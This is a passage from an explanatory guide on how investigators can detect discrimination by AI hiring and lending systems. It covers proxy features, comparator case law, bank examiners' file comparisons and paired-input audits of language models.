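| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

"Husband" and "wife" are almost perfect proxies for sex, but the other values lower the column's overall score. Someone who guessed each person's sex from this column would be right 77 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for someone who always guessed "male". An investigator should therefore check each value separately.

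A perfect match in the data is not enough to make a proxy count as the protected trait. All 23 people in the records whose native country was Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. But the group is small, there is no good reason to think that their race determined their native country, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would probably reject the link between the two.

Weerts and colleagues suggest testing combinations of features by training a second model to predict the trait from them and measuring how well it does. At the warehouse company, this model could predict "woman" for the 400 people with both part-time work and a gap, and "man" for the other 600. It would be correct for about 820 of the 1,000 people, compared with about 500 for a coin toss. The second model should be of the same type as the one under investigation, because a simpler model may miss patterns that the original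 can capture. An investigator with full access can run the same test on a learned representation, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between the file and the score.

The measured correlation between a feature and a protected trait depends heavily on whose records the investigator uses. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool marketed worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta, and a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. He also warns of "proxy fishing", in which an investigator tries so many features, combinations and subgroups that some match a protected trait by luck. She should therefore confirm any match on fresh records. Even a reliable figure of 82 percent has no fixed legal meaning, because the European courts have never set a statistical threshold.

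### Testing whether the model uses it

To test whether the model uses a suspected proxy, the investigator changes only that proxy in an applicant's file and runs the file again. If removing the part-time work and the employment gap raises the applicant's score from 57 to 62, the model uses the combination. For a numerical proxy such as years of experience, she can try every plausible value and plot the scores.

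The legal threshold is fairly low. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that the proxy must have significantly influenced the outcome but need not have been the main cause. A mere background circumstance does not count. In their example, a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from the changing room. Her sex is a background circumstance, since only a woman could have been in the room, but the gym dismissed her for theft.

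This test becomes ambiguous when features affect one another. Suppose a model selects programmers by their years of programming experience and almost ignores what they studied. One method changes an applicant's degree to computer science while holding her experience fixed, and her score barely moves. But if she had really studied computer science, she would probably have started programming earlier and have more experience. A second method lets her experience change with the degree, and her score changes a lot. Weerts and colleagues describe both methods, and neither is obviously wrong.

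Photographs and free text are harder still. Common tools can show which pixels a score is most sensitive to, but not whether the model is responding to skin color or to another feature of the same part of the face. To find out, an investigator would need pictures that differ only in skin color. In a résumé, a writing style more common among women is harder to remove than the word "women's."

### When the match is imperfect

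The warehouse model has capacity and use, but many lawyers would still treat its combination as a matter of disparate impact. The 40 men lose the same five points as the 360 women, for the same entries in their files. Almost any useful feature correlates with race or sex to some extent. If correlation were enough to prove disparate treatment, impact claims would become treatment claims, and employers would lose the chance to justify sensible requirements. An example from Tschantz supports this objection. The gene variant behind sickle cell anemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, but it would be odd to accuse a model of race discrimination for using it to predict the disease.

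Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on why the model penalizes it, not just on its correlation with the protected trait. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy more narrowly, as a feature that predicts the outcome only because of its link to the trait. An investigator can check this with the old hiring records if the vendor kept a copy that includes the column for sex.

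Imagine that the company's former managers hired half of the men and a quarter of the women and paid no attention to part-time work or gaps:

| Past applicants | With part-time work and a gap | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 90 of 360 (25%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
| Men hired | 20 of 40 (50%) | 230 of 460 (50%) |
| All hired | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 265 of 600 (44%) |

A model that isn't given sex as an input learns from the bottom row to mark down part-time work with a gap. But within each sex, that combination made no difference to the managers' decisions. It predicts them only because most people who have it are women, so the five-point penalty is the managers' preference for men in another form. If the managers had objected to the gaps themselves, the rates would have differed within each sex, and disparate impact would be the natural claim. The 40 men are in much the same position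 as the Bulgarian shopkeeper, because they lose points for resembling the people the managers disfavored.

No court has adopted this definition as its test, and Hellman shows that it misses some cases. Zip codes help predict whether borrowers will repay partly because they reflect income and wealth. They would therefore still be useful to a lender that controlled for race, so the narrow definition doesn't count them as a proxy for race. A definition based on history would count them, because past discrimination helps explain who lives where. But it would probably not cover a life insurer's use of membership in a Facebook support group for a genetic disease to charge higher premiums, because past discrimination didn't create the link between membership and the disease. The American intent test would cover neither case unless someone chose the feature because of its link to the protected trait.

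Hellman concludes that measurement can't settle whether something is a proxy, because calling it one means that the law should treat it like the protected trait itself. Whether it should depends on what "because of" means and on why the law protects the trait. If "because of" refers to a decision-maker's reasons rather than to causes, a model almost never uses a proxy unless a person told it to. Hellman thinks it refers to causes, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds tends to demean them. On her view, penalizing graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, would count as sex discrimination. Zip codes are a closer case, but their association with redlining makes them a plausible proxy for race. A university's preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college would not count, even if the university adopted it to admit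 more Black students.

Her diagnosis helps explain why American and European courts can disagree about the same feature, but her criterion is hard to apply to learned proxies. People recognize Wellesley as a women's college, while a weighted mixture of forty entries has no public meaning and may track sex more closely than any college does. A test based on what an exclusion expresses could therefore permit the proxies that are hardest to notice. For those, the comparison within each sex is more useful, because an investigator can make it without knowing what the mixture represents.

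## Finding real comparators in past decisions

Hiring rates within each sex can help explain why a model penalizes something, but they can't show that the company treated Ana worse than a particular man who was no better qualified. The traditional way to show that is to find such a man and compare his file with hers. If the company's past decisions include one, most of the argument will be about whether the two files are similar enough.

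### How similar a comparator must be

The Supreme Court has never required a comparator to match the plaintiff exactly. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a company accused two white workers and a Black worker of stealing antifreeze and fired only the white workers. The Court let their claim proceed and remarked that "precise equivalence in culpability" was not the ultimate question. It has given little further guidance, so the appeals courts have developed their own tests.

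*Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012) is a leading example of the looser approach. The Postal Service fired Denise Coleman, a Black mail clerk, after she told her psychiatrist that she had thoughts of killing her supervisor. Two white men at the same facility had threatened a co-worker with a knife, and the Postal Service only suspended them. The trial judge rejected the comparison, partly because the men had different jobs and direct supervisors. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, accepted it because the same manager had been responsible for the discipline and the same rule on violence applied. The court held that comparators must be alike "in all material respects", but that a difference matters only if it makes the comparison effectively useless.

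The Eleventh Circuit used the same phrase in *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019) but applied it much more strictly. Lewis, a Black detective, had a heart condition, and her doctor advised against the Taser shock or pepper spray that her police chief required in training. The department put her on unpaid leave and then fired her. It had given two white men who failed fitness tests 90 days to remedy the problem. The court held that the men were not valid comparators because they had failed a different requirement, under different policies, years later. Under *Lewis*, a comparator will ordinarily have engaged in the same basic conduct, under the same policy and usually the same supervisor, and will share the claimant's work or disciplinary history.

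The majority reasoned that discrimination means treating like cases differently, so a court must first establish that the cases are alike. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that such a demanding test at the first step would end sound claims before employers had to explain themselves. The law professor Suzanne Goldberg had made a broader objection in "Discrimination by Comparison" (2011): many people work in small workplaces or do a job that nobody else does, so they may have no comparator even if their employer discriminates against them. The next ruling in *Lewis* supports the critics, because a panel of the same court found later in 2019 that Lewis's other circumstantial evidence was enough for a jury.

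### The UK's hypothetical comparator

British claimants don't need a real comparator. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates directly if it treats a person less favorably because of a protected trait than it treats "or would treat" others. A tribunal can therefore compare the claimant with an imagined person who lacks the trait but shares all other relevant circumstances. EU directives and Dutch equal treatment law contain similar wording.

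In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), Joan Shamoon, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland, lost her role in appraising constables after some of them complained about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors kept that role, but nobody had complained about them, so the House of Lords ruled that they were not true comparators. Her claim therefore depended on how the police would have treated a man who had attracted the same complaints, and it failed because she had no evidence that they would have treated him better.

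Colleagues who match only partly can still supply such evidence, and tribunals often build the imaginary person from several of them. This makes the British approach more forgiving than *Lewis*, although the claimant still has to persuade a tribunal about something that never happened. (With a working copy of an AI decision system, an investigator can simply run the imaginary person's file.)

### How bank examiners compare files

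Courts usually start with one claimant and look for someone comparable, but bank examiners start with a stack of loan files and no complaint, so they need a procedure for deciding which files to compare. The most detailed one is the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which five federal supervisors of banks, savings institutions and credit unions issued in 2009. They were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve Board, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA).

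Examiners first choose a "focal point", a combination of loan product, market, decision center, period, protected group and comparison group. One example is Hispanic and white applicants for car loans at one processing center over the past year. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race and sex, but for most consumer loans examiners may have to infer them from names.

They then draw two samples, one of denials in the protected group and one of approvals in the comparison group, normally from the preceding 12 months:

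| Files available | Fewest to review | Most to review |
|---|---|---|
| 5–50 denials | All | 50 |
| 51–150 denials | 51 | 100 |
| More than 150 denials | 75 | 150 |
| 20–50 approvals | 20 | Five times the denial sample, up to 50 |
| 51–250 approvals | 51 | Five times the denial sample, up to 125 |
| More than 250 approvals | 100 | Five times the denial sample, up to 300 |

For example, an examiner might review 60 of 120 denials and 100 to 300 of 400 approvals. Examiners normally don't attempt the comparison if there are fewer than five denials or 20 approvals.

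The examiners discard every applicant who was clearly qualified or clearly unqualified and keep the "marginal" ones. In the agencies' experience, discrimination is more likely among these because loan officers have more discretion over close cases and can help an applicant qualify. According to the FDIC's *Fair Lending* appendix, a denial may be marginal if the applicant narrowly missed the requirement that the lender gave as its reason, or if the lender decided unusually fast. An approval may be marginal if the applicant barely met the standard, or if the lender waived a requirement. If examiners find few marginal approvals, they pull more files. They may find more, or they may confirm that the lender approves marginal applicants so rarely that its marginal denials are unlikely to involve unequal treatment.

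Next, the examiners enter each marginal applicant's qualifications in a spreadsheet and correct for unequal help. Suppose a lender counted a white applicant's overtime pay, which lowered his debt-to-income ratio to 42 percent, and approved him. It ignored a Black applicant's overtime and denied him at 46 percent. If counting the overtime would have lowered the Black applicant's ratio to 41 percent, the examiners use 41 percent. Otherwise, the lender's unequal treatment would make him look less qualified.

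For each reason for denial, the examiners rank the denied applicants by how close they came to meeting the requirement, and the one who came closest is the benchmark. They compare every marginal approval with the benchmark, and any approved applicant who was no better qualified is an "overlap". They then check whether the overlaps were also no better qualified than the other denied applicants. If there are no overlaps, the lender has nothing to explain. If there are some, the examiners ask the lender for its reasons and test them.

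This procedure avoids much of the dispute over *Lewis* because it doesn't require an identical comparator. An approved applicant with a worse record than the benchmark is stronger evidence than one with an identical record, even though he is less similar to her.

The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023) tells examiners to treat any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as an apparent violation, even if the comparison consists of only two files. Examiners don't have to show prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate beyond the difference in treatment, though the OCC adds that an unexplained difference may indicate intent. Because examiners deliberately pick marginal files, the share of overlaps in a sample doesn't show how often the lender discriminates overall. For large volumes, the OCC relies mainly on statistical modeling.

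### What the agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

This procedure remained largely intact when federal regulators began dropping disparate impact. The OCC removed disparate impact from its booklet in July 2025, the FDIC removed it from its manual in August, and the NCUA, which supervises credit unions, did the same in September, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025) now begins its account of proof with the two methods that the FDIC uses, overt and comparative evidence of disparate treatment. It previously began with three methods that courts recognize. The Federal Reserve had released nothing similar when Alix wrote about the changes for the trade publication Bank Director.

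The sample sizes for approvals and denials are the same as in 2009. (The FDIC's separate table for loan pricing omits 101 to 150 approvals, because its largest category starts above 150 and the one below stops at 100. In the original and the OCC's version, the largest category starts above 100.) The OCC (2026) lists no replacement for its fair lending booklet among its bulletins up to December 2.

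On July 23, 2026, the CFPB deleted the paragraph on the three methods from the procedures it uses to screen lenders for risk (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). It also dropped several questions about redlining, including whether a lender has mapped its applications. For full examinations, however, the CFPB (2026) is still "temporarily adopting" the interagency procedures. Comparing files has probably become more important, since it is one of the main methods the agencies have left.

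### Adapting the method to a decision log

An AI decision system may leave better records than a loan officer. If the warehouse company logged each applicant's entries, score and outcome, an investigator can use the log much as an examiner uses loan files. Her focal point would be one job, one period and one pair of groups. She should also hold the model version, the prompt and the cutoff fixed. A man who advanced in May under version 2 is a poor comparator for a woman whom version 3 rejected in June. Two applicants for the same job in the same period who were assessed with the same version, prompt and cutoff had the same decision-maker and the same policy, so this part of the *Lewis* test is easier to meet than in most workplaces.

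She should match applicants on the data the scoring model received. If a résumé lists six years of experience but the software that reads résumés recorded three, she should use three to test the model. She then compares the log with the original résumés to find out whether the reading software makes more mistakes with women's files. FDIC examiners run a similar check before they rely on a bank's own review. They verify a tenth of the files, up to 50 per group, partly to see whether the decision-makers relied on the recorded data at the time.

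Exact matching soon becomes impossible as the number of entries grows. Ten yes-or-no entries can produce 1,024 different files, so 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination, and a real system may use forty entries. The benchmark method works better because it only requires a man who is no better on the job-related entries. The investigator still has to know which direction counts as better on each entry, but she can take that from the company's stated criteria.

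Even an exact match may not help show discrimination. If the investigator matches applicants on every entry that a trained model receives, including attendance at a women's college, they will normally have the same score, however heavily the model relies on proxies for sex. She therefore has to leave the suspected proxies out of the match. The company may reply that the omitted entries are real differences between the applicants, and the dispute then returns to whether each entry predicts anything among men alone and among women alone.

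The reason for looking near the cutoff also changes. A model doesn't exercise discretion in close cases, but a small deduction changes the outcome only in those cases. If the cutoff is 60 and the model takes five points off every woman's score, only women who would otherwise have scored 60 to 64 lose a place. A woman who would have scored 80 still advances with 75. If the log contains scores, the investigator can compare them across the whole range and find the deduction even among people who advanced.

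A language model's scores vary between runs, and the log usually holds only one score per file, so a single narrow overlap proves little. Several overlaps that all favor men are more informative.

Many companies also let staff override the score. Lenders call approving someone below the cutoff a low-side override and denying someone above it a high-side override. Under the interagency procedures for credit scoring, examiners should focus mainly on these overrides. If a recruiter advanced a man who scored 57 because he had worked nights, the investigator should look for women who had also worked nights and scored at least 57 but were not advanced. This comparison is a good way to test the recruiter, but it tests the model poorly because it assumes the score measures applicants fairly. Ana and a man may both score 57 even though her qualifications are worth 62 and his are worth 57.

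### Five applicants for promotion

Suppose the warehouse company also uses a model to screen its own staff for promotion to supervisor. The model gives four points for each year of experience, five for a forklift license and ten for each point of the last manager's rating, which runs from 1 to 5. Anyone with at least 60 points advances. The investigator has the log but not this formula, and the company says it rejected both women for lack of experience.

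| Applicant | Sex | Years of experience | License | Manager's rating | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Woman | 6 | Yes | 3 | 59 | Rejected |
| Gina | Woman | 4 | No | 4 | 56 | Rejected |
| Hugo | Man | 5 | Yes | 4 | 65 | Advanced |
| Ivan | Man | 5 | No | 4 | 60 | Advanced |
| Jonas | Man | 9 | Yes | 3 | 71 | Advanced |

She sets Jonas aside because he is well above the cutoff. Eva came closest to having enough experience, so she is the benchmark. Hugo and Ivan both have less experience than Eva, and neither has a license that she lacks. Both men are therefore overlaps on experience and licenses, and the company has to explain why they advanced and Eva didn't. Neither man overlaps with Gina, because each has a year more experience than she does.

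Five files would be too few for an examiner, who needs at least 20 approvals, but they would give Eva a concrete comparison to take to a lawyer.

### When the matching variable is biased

The company's obvious answer is that the manager rated Hugo and Ivan 4 and Eva 3, so they are not similar to her in all material respects. If the investigator adds the rating to her match, both overlaps disappear and she finds nothing for the company to explain.

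Suppose, though, that the manager who rated all five gave women one point less than men for the same work. Without that markdown, Eva would have had a 4 and scored 69, Gina would have had a 5 and scored 66, and both would have advanced. The model doesn't use sex and applies the same formula to everyone, but both women lost their places because of their sex. The investigator matched on the rating, so Eva's comparators had to have received the same markdown or been worse at the job. From that comparison, the investigator concluded that the company treated similar people alike.

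Statisticians who work on employment cases call this a tainted variable. Like ratings, past pay, disciplinary warnings and earlier promotions can carry a former manager's bias. Under *Lewis*, claimants need comparators who share their disciplinary history. If a supervisor writes women up for things he overlooks in men, that requirement helps hide the unequal treatment. The score itself is tainted if the model deducts points for a protected trait.

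Choosing files by their score can also hide the bias. The manager marks each woman down ten points, so a woman whose record deserved 61 would have scored 51, and an investigator who pulled only files between 55 and 65 would miss her. The band should extend at least as far on each side of its midpoint as the largest effect the investigator suspects.

Dropping the rating can also create a false overlap, because Hugo may be better at the job than Eva. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a statistical analysis doesn't have to include every measurable factor to count as evidence, and that an omission normally affects its weight. An employer can still argue that the missing factor explains the whole difference.

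The investigator should therefore run the comparison with and without the rating and report both results. She should also look for a measure that the manager didn't control, such as the share of orders that each person's shift sent out late. If men with a late rate under 2 percent have an average rating of 4.1, and women with the same late rate average 3.1, the rating is probably tainted, provided their shifts were equally difficult to run. She can then add a point to each woman's rating and repeat the comparison, much as bank examiners recalculate a borrower's debt ratio when the lender ignored his overtime. With that adjustment, Hugo and Ivan would again be overlaps for Eva.

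The corrected comparison still does not identify Gina, because Ivan has a year more experience and she now has the higher rating, so neither is plainly better qualified. Only someone who knows how the model weighs experience against ratings, or can rerun it with the corrected entry, can tell that she would have scored 66 to his 60.

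## Testing with paired inputs that differ in one trait

No man in the warehouse company's log was similar enough to Gina to show how the company would have treated her if she were a man. An investigator with a working copy of the system can instead take an applicant's file, change only the signal of the protected trait, and run both versions. In this paired-input test, two versions that receive different decisions are a discordant pair. The applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both.

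### From human employers to software

Social scientists have tested employers in a similar way for about fifty years. In a correspondence study, they send out fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. The best-known example is a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50 percent more callbacks than résumés with distinctively Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). The economists Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

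A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so researchers usually vary the résumés as well as the names and compare averages. With roughly 770 applications per company, those averages can suggest that a company discriminates, but they can't show what one recruiter would have done with the same applicant under another name. The applicants are also fictitious, so nobody in such a study has lost a job.

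With software, an investigator can submit both versions of a file to the same decision-maker. If the investigator starts a new session, a stored model scores the second version without any record of the first. The file can also belong to a real person whom the company rejected. The altered version then serves as a comparator with the same experience, disciplinary record and other characteristics that the strictest American courts require to match. Those courts have mostly compared real employees, so a judge may prefer to treat the rerun as expert evidence, but it still tests whether someone who differed only in the trait would have been treated differently.

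### Preparing the files

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used a public records request to get real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used the applications of the 801 people who had submitted both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and had language models rate every version from 1 to 5.

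Real files are better than invented ones because they contain the oddities that a deployed system has to handle. The warehouse company's investigator should take her files from the decision log, including files from both men and women and plenty from applicants near the cutoff.

Changing only the name on a résumé is rarely enough. Gaebler and colleagues also changed pronouns and titles to match the name, replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, and removed references to husbands and wives. Age is harder to change. An investigator who moves a date of birth by twenty years must also move or delete the graduation date, and thirty years of work experience will still reveal the applicant's age. An affiliation can signal race or religion, but deleting "treasurer of the Black students' association" also deletes evidence that the applicant can keep accounts, so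 it is better to make her treasurer of another students' association of about the same size.

The next step is to check that readers notice the trait. In an earlier version of their paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler and colleagues had the models state each fictitious applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended trait more than 90 percent of the time, about as often as human readers identify the trait from names. The investigator should also ask about age and social class. If those answers differ between the two versions too, she has changed more than one trait.

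A tester can't question a trained scoring model, so she has to check whether the signal of the trait, such as a name, reaches it. If the résumé-reading software discards names before scoring, both versions of the résumé will get the same score, however the model would have treated the names.

Comparing a résumé under the name "Lakisha" with the same résumé under "Emily" is a better test for racial bias than comparing it with a nameless copy. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports an audit in which some models scored résumés lower when they carried a name, whatever race it suggested, and others scored them higher. A gap between "Lakisha" and no name may therefore have nothing to do with race.

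### Running both versions

The investigator should use the deployer's own prompt, model version, job description and cutoff. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, switched off hidden reasoning where they could, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Those choices make sense for comparing fourteen models, but an employer that asks for a score and a written assessment may get different results.

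Gaebler and colleagues kept the default settings, and they report in their *Supplemental Material* that ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point between runs on a scale of 1 to 5. Suppose the warehouse company uses a language model with similar variation. The investigator runs Ana's file 40 times under her own name and 40 times as "Adam". The model advances the file 14 times as Ana and 26 times as Adam. At these rates, if the investigator had run each version only once, there would have been about a one in eight chance that Ana would advance and Adam would not, wrongly suggesting that the model favored Ana. The investigator should also alternate the two versions, so that an unannounced update by the vendor affects both equally.

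The investigator also needs a control, because a language model's output can shift with almost any change of wording. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, replacing a white name with a Black one changed the decision of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15 percent. But most of these changes canceled out, leaving a net gap of 3 percentage points in favor of Black names. Many of the changes may have been reactions to a particular name. To test for this, she can replace Ana with Emma, another woman's name. If that changes the outcome nearly as often as replacing Ana with Adam, sex is probably not the main reason for the changes.

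If a system ranks people, she should put the edited file back into the original pool and leave the other files unchanged. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, made the same change to every candidate and then ranked the edited candidates only against one another. If a system took five points off every woman, a ranking of women alone would not change and nobody would drop off the shortlist, so their rank and shortlist measures would miss the deduction. Their separate comparison of raw scores would catch it.

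For every run, she should record the score, the final decision, and any failure to answer. One of the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave unusable output in nearly a quarter of cases. If failures are more common for one group, leaving them out can hide a real difference between the groups or create a false one.

### What audits of language models have found

Two other large audits used related designs that were not strictly paired. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned names to invented résumés and compared group averages. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) had models choose between two candidates with different qualifications and statistically estimated how much each trait affected the choice.

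| Audit | Files and models | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real applications in eight versions each; 11 models | Slightly higher ratings for women and for non-white applicants |
| An and colleagues | About 361,000 invented résumés; one model at first, later five | Higher scores for women; lower scores for Black men in most models |
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 racial pairs for each of 14 models | The one 2023 model favored white and male names; later models favored Black and female names or neither |
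| Wang and colleagues | 70,800 choices for each of 29 models, in 177 occupations | Among models trained to follow instructions, women chosen 13 percent more often, Black candidates 8 percent more, disabled candidates 6 percent less |

The effects are mostly small. Gaebler and colleagues found that the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, and that the gaps would be largest if the employer accepted only the highest ratings. The pattern held on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

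The audit by An and colleagues shows why an investigator should test combinations of traits. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.07 points below white candidates on average. But Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, so the two effects nearly canceled. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. Compared with a similar white man, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, and a Black woman 1.7 points more likely. The team later tested four more models and published the results in *PNAS Nexus*. The team's summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favored women.

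Instead of relying on names, Wang and colleagues put a block of text in each résumé that stated the candidate's sex and race and whether they reported a disability. This removes any doubt about whether the model could pick up the trait, and it allowed them to test disability, which no name signals. But it is less realistic, since few people state their race on a résumé. In the correspondence studies they used for comparison, human employers gave 32 percent fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41 percent fewer to disabled ones.

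### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues think the main explanation is the age of the model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favored either. The usual suspected cause is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned from general text and train it further to follow instructions and respect certain norms. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers slightly overcorrected for bias at this stage.

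Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten models with their versions from before post-training. After post-training, the advantage for women and for Black candidates was about five times as large, and the penalty for disability was two and a half times as large. But the weight on qualifications also became three to four and a half times as large, because the earlier versions had chosen almost at random. Much of the change therefore came from the models starting to respond to what was in the files. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weight on qualifications, while the disability penalty grew more slowly.

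The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored men, while An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favored women. Differences between versions sold under the same name may account for part of this, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 that also disagreed. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation. The task and the wording of the question seem to matter a great deal.

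Results also depend on the type of system. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated screening by models that retrieve the résumés closest to a job description, and found significant discrimination, especially against Black men. According to their university, the University of Washington, the models favored white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent of the time. Those figures measure how often a group was favored, not by how much, so they look more dramatic than the percentage-point gaps in the other audits. In lending, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang changed the race in real mortgage applications, and the language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities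 in mortgage lending*.

The warehouse company therefore can't tell from a published audit whether its own system favors men or women. Even an audit of the same model may have used a different prompt, and changing the prompt alone can reverse the result.

### Two methods for applicant-tracking software

Two papers from August 2026 propose ways to test the software employers use to manage job applications. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write résumés for 100 fictitious candidates and nine altered versions of each. A ranking model then drew up a ten-person shortlist for each of five jobs. Depending on the version, between 1.6 and 3.2 percent of candidates joined or dropped off a shortlist, and none of the 90 checks failed.

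The share of candidates who moved on or off the shortlists, 3.2 percent, looks small because most candidates were never near the cutoff. At that rate, 16 of 500 candidates moved, so 8 of the 50 on the shortlists lost their places. The test also can't attribute those losses to one trait, because each of the nine versions changes at least two, although the paper describes its method as changing one at a time. One of the two versions with the most movement made the candidate female, older and disabled. Others added a second language, which many employers would regard as a qualification. The paper presents the results as a worked example, not as findings about a deployed product.

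Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests one decision at a time, which is closer to what a claimant needs. His program resets a person's protected traits, and any proxies the auditor has listed, to the values of the more successful group. It then scores the file again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. He tried it on census records and on data about criminal defendants, not on job applications. Barach counts someone as harmed if the reset would have reversed their rejection. Reviewing the 5 percent of census decisions with the largest changes turned up 55 percent of the people harmed, but because of that definition, the figure measures how well his ranking finds the decisions his own test flags and is not independent evidence of discrimination.

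Resetting all the traits together would catch Carla, whom the warehouse company's system rejected because of her age and sex combined. It would not show which trait was responsible, so an investigator should then test changing one trait at a time. If men are the more successful group, the program resets every file to male, so a man's sex never changes and the program would miss any man rejected for being a man. This could be a serious gap, since several of the audits above found models that favor women.

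### When the name changes more than the trait

American parents' choice of names varies with income and education as well as race. If a model scores "Lakisha" below "Emily", the gap may partly reflect class, which Title VII does not protect. Gaebler and colleagues took twenty names for each group from North Carolina's voter file and found that the choice of name within a group made little difference. This rules out a few odd names as the explanation but not class, because they picked the names most strongly associated with each group, and all twenty may carry similar class associations. An investigator can add white names common in poor families and Black names common in affluent ones, and see whether the gap follows race or class.

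Edited files can also become implausible. Ana's years on a women's football team make little sense on Adam's résumé, and a language model may mark the file down as inconsistent. Removing the team from both versions fixes this, but the investigator is then testing a file that Ana never submitted. The simplest solution would be to run the test with and without the team and report both results.

### When nothing changes

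A paired-input test can miss unequal treatment already reflected in the file. If a tester changed only Gina's recorded sex, her score would stay at 56 because the file would still include her manager's biased rating.

Changing the name on an application also leaves learned proxies in place, such as part-time work combined with an employment gap. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the Texas applications, the ratios between the groups' selection rates barely changed, and a separate model could still predict race and sex from the redacted files almost as well as before. A name-swapping test on a system that receives only redacted files would find no difference.

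A null result is therefore good evidence that the system doesn't respond to that signal in those files. To support a broader conclusion, the investigator also has to change the suspected proxies and check the inputs for earlier bias.

### Whether race can change on its own

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a federal appeals court said the "central question" is whether the employer would have acted the same way toward an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2019). The paired-input test puts this question into practice, but Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, thinks it is the wrong question.

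In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) starts from the widely held view that race is not a biological attribute, and that centuries of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity created racial categories. On this view, skin color and names are only signs of race, and changing the sign also changes how people interpret everything else about a person. Her example is a hoodie, which can have fatal consequences for one wearer and none for another. Similarly, changing only the name on a résumé changes how people read the rest of it, so the two versions differ in more than race. She concludes that finding a causal effect can't establish discrimination. Establishing discrimination requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given what it is. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*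 (2020), which she wrote with the philosopher Lily Hu, makes a similar case about sex.

The statisticians' standard reply comes from James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who propose changing the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race rather than the race itself. An experimenter can do this by changing the applicant's name and keeping the applicant's history the same. This fits the legal question fairly well, since an employer can act only on what it believes an applicant's race to be.

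Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race can't be neatly separated from perceiving other traits. Someone who perceives an applicant as Black may at the same time form beliefs about the applicant's income or schooling. A researcher who holds class constant then removes part of what it is to perceive race, while one who lets it vary must justify calling the whole effect discrimination. Either choice depends on a view about which differences should matter, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers tend to present it as a technical matter. The paper also disputes that the law defines disparate treatment as the effect of perceived race.

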